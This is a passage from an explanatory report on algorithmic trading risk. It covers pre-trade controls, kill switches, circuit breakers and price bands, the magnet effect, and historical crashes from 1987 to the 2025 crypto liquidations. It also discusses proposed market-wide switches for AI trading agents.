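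**Position caps** catch small orders that add up, as happened at Knight. The firm has to choose what counts towards the cap. Knight's purchases and sales nearly offset each other, so a cap on the difference between them would have counted only $350 million of its $6.65 billion in positions. Some Knight trading groups had position limits, but these ignored orders that had not yet traded. RTS 6 instead requires firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it.

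Message-rate limits catch a program stuck in a loop, whatever it is trading. RTS 6 requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on. Knight's router was making about 1,500 trades a second, so a throttle could have acted almost at once. Message-rate limits also seem to have triggered at least 226 of the 242 suspensions inside Citigroup's trading system. They don't catch a single huge order, and a firm has to set them high enough to allow legitimate trading at its busiest.

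Loss limits catch problems whatever the cause, but only after the firm has lost money, and they depend on accurate prices. They can also react late when the program itself is moving the market. Suppose a faulty program's buying pushes a share price from $10.00 to $10.10, and it pays $10.05 on average. At the latest price, its holdings show a profit of five cents a share. The loss appears only when the program stops buying and the price falls back. Knight had a loss limit that shut down trading automatically, but it covered only some of one trading group's strategies.

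**Staged release** means putting new code into use a little at a time. RTS 6 requires firms to test in a separate environment, set limits on a new algorithm before using it and have a designated person review any material change. Knight copied its code to the servers over several days, but the exchange's program hadn't started, so the new code probably had no real orders to handle during that time. If Knight had sent one small live order through each server on 1 August and held back the rest until somebody had checked the result, it would have found the fault at very little cost. Firms also need to test going back to the old code, because Knight spread the error when it did so.

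These checks protect a firm only if staff can't bypass them. According to the CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a researcher at the investment firm Two Sigma changed live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The firm settled the resulting SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025.

**A kill switch** can stop almost any kind of error if somebody notices the error and presses the switch. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately, on every trading venue, and to identify which algorithm and trader each order came from. Without that information, staff may have to choose between stopping the whole firm and hunting for the fault, as Knight's staff did. The US rule doesn't mention a kill switch. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had already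 bought.

### Do firms have these controls?

In 2025, the FCA reported that all ten of the trading firms it reviewed had adequate pre-trade controls, and that their yearly self-assessments were generally better than in its 2018 review. Most weaknesses were in the people and procedures around the controls. At some firms, nobody had recorded who was responsible for a control, or compliance staff didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge traders. Some tested new algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulations. The better firms sent small pilot trades first and added each new episode of market stress to their test data.

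The review is more reassuring about whether controls exist than about whether they would work. The FCA read the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings, but it doesn't report testing any firm's system with a bad order. Knight's compliance department had also reviewed the firm's controls before the failure. It listed the existing controls, confirmed they functioned as intended and concluded that the firm complied with the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The Prudential Regulation Authority found a similar gap at Citigroup, which tested each system separately but never followed an order through all of them.

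The FCA sample was also small and covered firms that trade with their own money, not banks like Citigroup. The FCA said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to an information request, that it had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements that a firm has made or will make a specific improvement. It had sent no further data requests since the review.

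The 2022 crash prompted European supervisors to carry out a wider check in 2024. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA reported that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust". ESMA doesn't say how many firms fell short.

Much of ESMA's advice addresses faults like Citigroup's. A soft block should take some effort to dismiss, such as retyping the order's details, and several soft blocks at once should alert the monitoring staff. Firms should record how often each control triggers and use those figures when they adjust the control. A firm that outsources its trading algorithms must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. RTS 6 requires an independent function to monitor trading in addition to the trader, and ESMA says that neither the head of the trader's desk nor the IT department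 qualifies.

### What the European briefing says about AI

ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their yearly self-assessments and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions, although RTS 6 doesn't mention AI specifically. ESMA's most specific warning is about gradual change. A firm has to retest an algorithm after a material change, but if it adjusts a model slightly every week, no single change may count as material. After a year, the model could behave quite differently from the version the firm tested.

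ESMA also notes that some firms use AI to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human review. It tells firms to consider the full range of signals when they set their limits. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't class AI-based trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. In any case, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, according to *The AI Act is coming for your trading system* (Glah, 2026).

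ESMA's advice to write hard blocks into the trading algorithm's own code where possible is open to question. This guarantees that the check runs on every order, but any mistake in changing the code could then break the limit. Power Peg's counter was a limit of this kind, and Knight accidentally disabled it while reorganising the program around it. Many firms in the FCA review ran their checks on a separate internal server, where a faulty update to the algorithm or a retrained model would leave the limit in place.

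## Can trading halts stop a fast crash?

A firm's own limits can stop one faulty program, but they do little about a fall in which many sound programs sell together. Exchanges try to contain such falls with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast. The results vary widely. Prices began to recover shortly after a five-second pause in Chicago in 2010, but China's regulator withdrew a new circuit breaker after four trading days in 2016 because it seemed to make investors sell faster.

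### What a pause does

While trading is paused, the price can't fall, so it can't set off more stop-loss orders or hedging sales. But sell orders that the fall has already triggered wait for trading to resume, and if no new buyers have arrived by then, the price drops again.

Whether a halt works depends mostly on what buyers do during it. A fund manager who sees a share down 15% can check whether the company has bad news, whether the price data are right and how much cash the fund can spend.

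Exchanges usually reopen with an auction, which also helps. Suppose programs place orders to sell 10,000 shares at any price, and the order book holds bids for only 1,600 near $10.00, followed by scattered bids down to $8.00. In continuous trading, the sale could reach the $8.00 bids. If investors use a five-minute pause to add bids for 10,000 shares at $9.90, all 10,000 shares sell at $9.90 in the auction.

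A halt also has costs. An investor who needs cash can't sell, and a trader can't finish a half-completed hedge.

### The 7, 13 and 20 percent thresholds

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. The current version dates from 2013 and compares the S&P 500 with its previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
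| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so after a halt at 7% the next one comes at 13%. Trading stops on all US stock exchanges at the same time, and in index futures too.

On 6 May 2010, the rule required the Dow Jones index to fall 10% before trading halted, and it never fell that far. The S&P 500 fell as much as 8.58%, which would have triggered a halt at around 2:45 p.m. under today's rule. The futures began to recover just after that, but a halt would probably still have prevented most of the extreme prices in individual shares.

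### Price bands for single shares

A market-wide rule does not stop a crash in a single share. After 2010, US exchanges and regulators designed Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a moving price band for each share and forbids trades outside it. The band is centred on a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It extends 5% in each direction for most large companies' shares and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands.

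Suppose recent trades in a large company's shares average $40.00. The price band then runs from $38.00 to $42.00. If a sudden sale uses up every bid down to $38.00, the unsold shares stay on offer at that price, and buyers have 15 seconds to take them all. If they don't, the exchange that lists the shares pauses trading for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

A slower slide can escape the rule, because the average falls too. Suppose that the same share, after trading steadily at $40.00, starts to lose 40 cents a minute. If trades are evenly spaced, the five-minute average soon runs $1.00 above the latest price, and the band follows it down:

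| Minutes since the slide began | Latest price | Five-minute average | Bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | $40.00 | $38.00 |
| 5 | $38.00 | $39.00 | $37.05 |
| 10 | $36.00 | $37.00 | $35.15 |
| 15 | $34.00 | $35.00 | $33.25 |
| 20 | $32.00 | $33.00 | $31.35 |

The share has lost 20% in 20 minutes without a pause. The actual rule moves the reference price only when the average has changed by at least 1%, so the real band would lag a little behind the one in the table, but the price would still stay inside it. A steady slide reaches the bottom of a 5% band only if it is faster than about 1.5% a minute. The average also counts every trade equally, so if trading speeds up during the fall, the latest and lowest prices dominate the average and the band drops even faster.

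The band drifts with the price partly by design. A company that loses a major lawsuit may really be worth 20% less, and a rule that held its price up would only delay the change. The band is meant to catch sudden gaps in the order book. The market-wide thresholds are measured from the previous close, so they don't drift, but only a fall in the whole index triggers them.

### More than a thousand halts in one morning

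The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015. US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in Asia. At its lowest, the S&P 500 was down about 5.3%, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. When the fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell those shares. That morning, many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late and others were paused, so arbitrageurs could neither value the funds' holdings reliably nor sell the shares to protect themselves. They bid much less for the funds or withdrew. One fund that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts fell by more than 40% before recovering.

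Halts in the funds then caused further problems. Traders who used a fund to hedge their individual shares lost the hedge whenever trading in the fund paused, which gave them a reason to quote less in the shares as well.

The bands also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund whose basket is worth $76 reopens at $50 because few buyers took part in the auction. The new band is centred on $50, so with a 5% limit the price can rise only to $52.50 before the fund risks another pause. Some funds halted repeatedly as their prices recovered.

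Each of these halts followed the rule correctly, but the rule applied to each security separately, even though a fund's price depends on hundreds of others. Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure. If an auction can't match the waiting orders at a price within set bounds, the exchange now extends the pause by five minutes and widens the bounds. That makes a reopening at $50 less likely, but arbitrageurs still can't sell shares during a halt.

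### Four trading days in China

China's circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5% from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5% threshold shortly after 1:10 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within about six minutes the index was down 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, the index was down 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the market closed within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged that the rule had led investors to sell early.

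The two thresholds were very close together for such a volatile market. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had minutes to do it. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The CSI 300 also fell about 5% on 11 January, when the rule was no longer in force. The circuit breaker didn't cause all of the selling, but the speed of the fall after each halt is hard to explain without it.

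### Why an approaching halt can speed up selling

Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described it in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), using a model of an investor who wants to spread a trade over time but may find the market closed.

Suppose a fund has to sell 60,000 shares by this evening. Selling half now and half in an hour costs $6,000 in price impact. Selling everything now costs $12,000. If a halt prevents the second sale, the fund pays $3,000 for the first half and another $20,000 because it has to raise the missing cash elsewhere. With a probability p of a halt, the expected cost of waiting is

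(1 − p) × $6,000 + p × $23,000 = $6,000 + p × $17,000

Waiting costs the fund less than selling everything at once only while p, the chance of a halt, is below about 35%. Above that, the fund sells everything at once, which pushes the price towards the threshold and raises p for everybody else. These numbers are invented, but in Subrahmanyam's model, too, a halt rule can make prices more variable and a halt more likely. He also found that when a second market stays open, trading and volatility can move there.

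Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, optimistic investors borrow money to hold more shares. An optimist with $100 of savings and $100 of debt owns $200 of shares. While the market is open, she can sell a little after each drop and repay part of the debt. If the market closes and reopens 50% lower, she has lost all her savings. Optimists therefore have to sell shares and repay debt before a halt, and the pessimists who buy those shares will pay only a lower price. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile and increases the chance that they reach the threshold that triggers a halt.

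Surprisingly, the circuit breaker adds more volatility when pessimists own only a small part of the market's wealth. Optimists then largely set the price on a normal day, but pessimists set it at the halt, so the price has further to fall.

The model measures the harm a halt does but not its main benefits, because everyone in it already understands the news and nobody needs time to find cash. Its halt also lasts for the rest of the day, which is much more like China's 7% rule than a 15-minute pause, during which a borrower is far less likely to lose everything.

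### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

It is hard to show that a halt threshold attracts prices. A price has to be falling fast to get near one, so the last stretch will usually look fast whether or not the threshold has any effect. Good studies therefore test whether prices speed up more as they near the threshold than their earlier movement would predict.

Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, tested whether share prices in Taiwan accelerated as they neared the daily limit, which was then a 7% move in either direction. They found that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one, which is the one that matters in a crash. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the magnet effect of price limits*, found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction for a few minutes and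 then traded again. The difference fits the theory that investors hurry to trade before a limit stops them, since they have less reason to hurry when the wait will be short, but the two markets also differ in other ways.

Market-wide halts are too rare for such tests. In October 1997, US trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow had fallen by 350 points. After it resumed, the index took about 24 minutes to reach the next threshold, 550 points, which closed the market early. The next halts came in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

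| Date | Time the S&P 500 was down 7% | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and helped calm the market.

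That is better evidence about reopening than about the magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March the index crossed the threshold almost at once, so investors had hardly any time to rush to sell before the halt. 18 March is the only day when the index took long enough to reach the threshold for the effect to be studied. The exchanges were also judging their own rule. The halts didn't stop the decline, since prices closed lower than at the halt on three of the four days, but they couldn't be expected to, because investors had a real reason to think shares were worth less.

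Overall, the evidence favours short pauses with thresholds far apart. The risk that traders will rush to trade before a halt is greatest when the next halt is close and could last until the following day.

### A halt for AI trading

Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, regardless of who or what is selling. In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets also need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She was concerned that AI agents might respond in the same way to the same trigger and so make a stressed market more volatile.

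CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* listed the kill switch among measures under consideration, and Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* said the Bank was exploring its use. Breeden's speech was more tentative. She said that simulations of AI traders, which the Bank is developing with the BIS and Germany's central bank, could help to examine the guardrails. The same research could also examine whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether the agents' goals could include public policy aims.

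In *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, Popowicz (2026) reported on 30 September that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey wanted an AI kill switch before new rules arrive. The term's possible meanings include a control that lets a bank shut down its own agents, which extends what trading firms already have, and a switch for a whole market, which would be new.

No working design for a market-wide AI switch exists. The Bank has not specified what would trigger one, which trades it would stop or who would operate it.

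There is some time to work these questions out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in November that important financial functions still make limited use of AI agents. The Committee wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of the firms that answered in full used agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all financial services, and Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

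### What the switch would have to detect

The US market-wide rule works because it depends on one public number that every exchange can see. A switch for AI trading would need data on which orders come from AI agents, and orders don't show this. Firms can trace each order to an algorithm, but a language model may choose what to sell and leave an ordinary VWAP program to sell it. The data would also have to cover every trading venue and arrive within seconds, whereas UK firms have until the end of the next working day to report completed trades to the regulator.

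Even with complete data, the operator would have to tell a fault from a sensible reaction. If bad news comes out and a thousand agents sell, they may all be right to sell. Breeden refers to faulty models, but Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee thinks agents could drain deposits and investments quickly even when each one works as its owner intended. A detector that checked only for faulty models would miss that case, and ordinary bad news would also trigger one that checked for many agents selling together.

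Even a small error rate would make the switch a nuisance. The London Stock Exchange trades for 510 minutes a day, or about 129,000 minutes a year. If an automatic detector checked the market once a minute and raised a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, it would halt trading by mistake about 13 times a year. If a real AI-driven crash came once in five years, there would be about 65 mistaken halts for every justified one.

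### Who would hold it, and what a mistake could do

An exchange could act fastest, because it already sees its own orders and has rules for pausing trades. But it can stop only its own market. Unlike the US, the UK also has no market-wide circuit breaker to build on; the London Stock Exchange pauses shares individually.

A regulator could take a wider view and answer to the public for its decision, but it would need live data and a direct connection to every venue. Officials who had to discuss the evidence first would often act too late. For example, sterling's main fall in 2016 took about 40 seconds. The company that supplies an AI model could switch it off for all customers at once, including those who use it to screen payments for fraud or run a help desk. The company might also be in another country.

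Members of an expert group convened by the Bank of England and the FCA had voiced similar doubts before Breeden's speech. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a discussion of whether AI agents might act too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to work. Some members also worried that using a kill switch could unintentionally disrupt critical functions.

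A halt in one market can damage another, even when the rule that triggers it is simple. An automatic pause in currency futures trading in Chicago appears to have worsened sterling's fall, because banks and trading firms that relied on futures prices then stopped quoting in the main currency market.

Stopping only the AI agents may not be safer, because agents can be buyers and market makers too. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has warned that they could threaten the supply of liquidity. A switch that removed them all would immediately threaten that supply too.

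The flash crash formula gives a rough size for the risk. In the earlier example, selling 100,000 shares lowered the price by $1, programs sold another 60,000 for each dollar of fall, and the price fell $2.50 in total. If AI agents account for a third of that automatic selling and half of the waiting bids, switching them off cuts the automatic selling to 40,000 shares per dollar but doubles the price impact of every sale. The first sale then lowers the price by $2, and each dollar of fall triggers sales that lower it by another $0.80. The total fall is 2 / (1 − 0.8) = $10, four times what it would have been with the agents left on.

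## What happens when conditions change but the rule does not?

Programs and people have followed a trading rule exactly as its designers intended and still lost heavily because the rule no longer suited the market. These cases differ from Knight's, where the router ran the wrong code, and Citigroup's, where a trader filled in the wrong field.

Suppose a fund buys any share that drops 3% in a day without news and sells it the next day. In ten years of past prices, such shares recovered by 1% on average. A new law that lets companies delay bad announcements could end this pattern, because more of the drops would reflect bad news that isn't public yet, and fewer shares would recover. Economists call this kind of lasting change in how a market behaves a regime change.

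The pattern could also end because other funds adopt the same rule. Their buying limits the drop to 2%, which leaves less to recover. If one of them then has to sell everything quickly, it pushes down the prices of the shares the others hold.

Finally, the rule's own trades could change the prices it relies on. This is most dangerous when a rule sells after prices fall, because the selling can cause the next fall. This risk is hard to see in past prices if they come from years when almost nobody used the rule.

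### Patterns that break when somebody uses them

Economists ran into this last problem in government policy. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Danielsson and Uthemann recount that when governments tried this, people changed how they negotiated wages and set prices. Inflation rose, but unemployment didn't fall.

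In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may not survive a change to another, because people choose how to act partly in response to the policy they face. This is now called the Lucas critique. The economist Charles Goodhart had already made a similar point, known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it to control behaviour. Suppose a regulator notices that banks with few risky loans rarely fail, and caps risky loans. Banks then have a reason to take the same risks through contracts that don't count as loans, and having few risky loans is no longer a good sign of safety.

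Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI models to predict responses to policy much better than the old statistical models did, if their training data include enough past policy changes. But the data contain no responses to a policy that nobody has tried.

### How portfolio insurance works

Portfolio insurance applies a selling rule to a whole fund. It aims to keep the fund's value above a chosen floor while letting it gain when shares rise. In one simple version, the fund holds

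shares = multiplier × (portfolio value − floor)

and keeps the rest in cash. With a portfolio of 100, a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 4, the fund holds 4 × 20 = 80 in shares. The table shows what it does after share prices fall by 10%.

| | At the start | After the fall | After the rule's sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 80 | 72 | 48 |
| Cash | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Total | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Amount above the floor | 20 | 12 | 12 |

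The fund can now hold only 4 × 12 = 48 in shares, so it sells 24. If prices keep falling, it keeps selling, and each further fall costs it less because it holds fewer shares. The floor holds as long as the fund can trade before prices drop by more than 25%, because a 25% drop would wipe out the original 20 above the floor.

This is a sensible rule for one fund in a large market. But the sale of 24 is 30% of the fund's original shareholding. If funds with $60 billion of shares follow the same rule, a 10% fall leads them all to sell at once, for a total of $18 billion. Suppose those sales lower prices by another 5%. Each fund's 48 in shares is then worth 45.6 and its new target is 38.4, so together the funds must sell another $5.4 billion. This is the feedback loop behind flash crashes, but here each dollar of fall triggers more automatic selling.

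### October 1987

Many US pension funds used portfolio insurance in 1987. Their advisers used computer models based on options theory to calculate how much each fund should hold in shares, and most adjusted the holding by trading index futures. After the crash that October, President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission, to investigate.

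The Commission traced the first fall to two pieces of news on 14 October, an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a bill to remove tax breaks for corporate takeovers. Portfolio insurers then sold more each day:

| Day in October 1987 | Portfolio insurers' futures sales | Change in the Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | $0.5 billion | −95 points |
| Thursday 15 | $1.0 billion | −57 points |
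| Friday 16 | $2.1 billion | −108 points |
| Monday 19 | $4.0 billion | −508 points |

On Monday, the Dow fell 22.6%. Three insurers sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly that day, and insurers also made over 40% of the futures sales not made by market makers. The Dow had lost 31% since the previous Tuesday, so a fund in the example above that hadn't managed to sell would have ended up below its floor.

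The Commission estimated that $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance, and that a typical model required selling over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. The models therefore required at least $12 billion of sales by Friday's close, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

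Other traders understood the rule and could see that the insurers had not yet sold as much as it required. Some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had sold the rest. Anyone who knows a rule can predict its trades, and here the expected sales were so large that traders acting ahead of them moved the market.

The Commission blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Insurers assumed they could sell quickly at close to the current price, which was true while few others needed to sell. But assets under portfolio insurance had more than quadrupled during 1987, so the market's earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what would happen when all these funds sold together. The strategy had also helped push prices up before the crash, because pension funds that felt insured bought more shares. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use the crash as their main example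 of a model that undermines itself because hedging based on it changes the market until prices no longer move as the model assumes.

### How much did portfolio insurance explain?

In its final report on the crash, the US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), rejected the idea of a self-feeding cascade of selling between insurers and arbitrageurs. It argued that such selling could explain at most a brief and limited adjustment between futures and share prices. It saw that adjustment as the result of a wider change in what investors thought shares were worth, not its cause.

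Two facts support the CFTC's doubts. Share prices also fell sharply in London and Tokyo, where portfolio insurance was much less common, although the Commission noted that US trading tended to lead other markets. And prices didn't recover within hours, as they do in a flash crash. The Dow took about two years to regain its August 1987 peak.

Economists can, however, question whether the sales were large enough to move prices so far. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, note that conventional models imply much smaller falls. Their own model, which adjusts for the different speeds at which markets operate, predicts a fall somewhat smaller than the 1987 crash but consistent with it. They suggest that the actual fall may have been larger because investors sold too fast. Fischer Black, who helped develop the theory of option pricing, observed in 1988 that the few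 very large sellers on 19 October all seemed to be following strategies that buy after rises and sell after falls. Some of them were mutual funds, which sold because their customers were withdrawing money.

Rule-driven selling probably explains much of the speed of Monday's fall, and investors' lower opinion of shares helps explain why prices stayed down. Danielsson and Uthemann name trading algorithms as the reason for the crash, which is more than this evidence can establish.

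### August 2007: the cost of a crowded strategy

In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds suffered their worst losses ever, although the wider stock market was fairly calm for the first few days. Nearly all of them were "quant" funds, which pick shares with statistical models. They buy some shares and sell others short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A general rise or fall in the market should therefore have little effect on them.

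The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and shorts the previous day's winners. With N shares, the amount it holds in share i is

−(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return)

If the average share rose 1% yesterday and another fell 2%, the strategy buys that share in proportion to the three-point gap. It profits when such gaps close.

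The next table shows its daily returns. The last column multiplies them by four to show the returns of a fund that borrows enough to hold $100 million of bought shares and $100 million of short positions with $25 million of its own capital.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy | Strategy with heavy borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.6% |
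| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.7% |

The strategy lost 6.85% over the three days, 7.6 times the size of a typical three-day movement based on its 2006 returns. Yet it lost only 0.43% over the whole week.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large quant fund, or a bank's trading desk, had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on sub-prime mortgages. It would have sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had shorted. That lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had shorted. The other funds lost money and closed positions to reduce their risk, which moved prices further in the same direction. Once the selling stopped, prices largely recovered.

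The strategy's success had made it more fragile. As more money went into funds that used it, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To match its 1998 return on its own capital, a fund in 2007 would have needed to borrow more than four times as much per dollar of that capital. The simulated strategy showed little sign of stress in August 1998, when a Russian default led to the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. By 2007, trouble in an unrelated market could affect the strategy through funds that invested in both.

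The evidence for this account is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative. Their follow-up with transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011), supports the account. Simulations suggested one short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally acted as market makers temporarily withdrew their capital.

A fund that reduced its risk also did badly. By simple addition, the heavily borrowed fund in the table would have lost about 4% from Tuesday to Friday if it had kept all its positions, and about 16% if it had halved them on Thursday evening. But a manager on Thursday couldn't know that prices would recover the next day, and a lender demanding more collateral might not have allowed the fund to keep its positions.

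### January 2015: the end of a promise

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank limited the value of the franc by promising to keep the euro at 1.20 francs or more. On 15 January 2015, it ended the policy without warning, and within minutes a euro bought less than one franc.

This was a simple regime change. A model fitted to more than three years of prices would have found that the euro almost never fell below 1.20 francs. More data from the same period would have strengthened that conclusion, because the central bank's promise kept the price above that level. The model could have learned little from those prices about when the bank would end its promise.

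Suppose a customer held a €100,000 bet on the euro with €4,000 of collateral and an order to sell at 1.19 francs. If the first available buyer offered 1.00, the customer lost about 20,000 francs, or €20,000 at the new rate. A broker that could not recover the missing €16,000 from the customer had to absorb it. Several brokers lost money, including IG Group and Saxo Bank, according to LeapRate's *Algo traders worsened the Swiss Franc crisis of January 15, 2015*.

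Trading algorithms seem to have made the disruption worse. *Judgment day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used currency trades marked to show whether an algorithm had taken part, and found that algorithmic trading appears to have damaged market quality by withdrawing liquidity and adding price movements that carried no information. An earlier version, *Judgement Day* (2018), adds that human traders did the opposite. The central bank at first stepped aside and later helped to calm the market, more through its signals than through its own trades.

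### October 2025: liquidation by rule

On 10 October 2025, the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Within 24 hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions, and Bitcoin dropped to 18% below its record high, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

Most crypto derivatives trading uses perpetual futures, contracts on a coin's price that never expire. A customer might put up $1,000 of collateral to hold a $10,000 bet that the price will rise. As *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains, a price fall of about 10% uses up the whole $1,000. The exchange therefore liquidates the position, closing it automatically before the price falls that far. Closing it means selling, so each liquidation can push the price down towards the level that triggers the next one.

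Liquidation protects the exchange only if the exchange can sell at close to the current price. If it sells a customer's $10,000 position for 11% less than the customer paid, the loss is $1,100, and the customer's $1,000 collateral is $100 short of what the exchange owes the trader on the other side. If the exchange's reserves can't cover such gaps, it closes winning traders' positions so that it no longer owes them more than it has, which is called auto-deleveraging.

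*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that crypto exchanges have to restore their finances by a rule that works immediately, because they often have no practical way to recover a debt later from customers who hold their own assets. The rule can still harm people who did nothing risky. A trader who owns a coin and has bet on its price falling as protection may lose that protection while the price is still dropping.

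On 10 October, auto-deleveraging closed about $2.05 billion of positions on Hyperliquid, an exchange with a public record of its trades. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) identifies three waves within five minutes, the largest worth $387 million. Prices were falling across many coins at once, so the exchange couldn't rely on stable prices in one market to offset losses in another.

Outside news started the fall, but the exchanges' rules then responded to prices that the exchanges' own sales were pushing down. Unlike the portfolio insurers of 1987, the exchanges kept up with the sales their rules required. Selling promptly protected them from their customers' debts but added to the selling when there were few buyers, so whether it was better than falling behind depends on whose losses one counts.

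### Why rare crises are hard for machines

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that machines suit decisions that recur often and can be measured well, and that machines are least reliable in rare crises. They say crises have common causes: too much borrowing, a rush for safe assets and uncertainty about who is in trouble. But authorities often learn only afterwards which data they needed. Before 2008, few people watched how banks packaged sub-prime mortgages, although that turned out to matter most.

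Having plenty of data doesn't solve this, because most of it describes ordinary days. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe financial institutions as maximising profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and trying only to survive on the remaining day. Ten years of trading provide about 2,500 days, so a model would have two or three crisis days to learn from, and each might come from a different type of crisis.

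On ordinary days, one firm's trades hardly affect the market, so a model can treat price changes as almost independent of what the firm does. In a crisis, the danger comes from how firms react to one another. Danielsson and Uthemann call this endogenous risk, and little of it shows up in past prices until the crisis has begun.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to study how banks react to a shock. A bank can stay, by keeping its investments and continuing to lend, or run, by selling and withdrawing credit. Each bank does best by doing what the others do. Danielsson applies this to AI in a column, *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*. After a small shock, fast AI systems would soon all stay and steady the market. After a large one, each would try to sell before the others, and a crisis that once took days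 or weeks might take minutes or hours.

He calls the result wrong-way risk. A firm trusts its AI system more after years of good results, but those results come from ordinary days, so trust may be greatest just before the system meets the conditions it is least prepared for. Portfolio insurance in 1987 and the quant funds in 2007 fit this pattern well. The claim about the speed of AI-driven crises is still a theoretical prediction, since no financial crisis has yet tested it.

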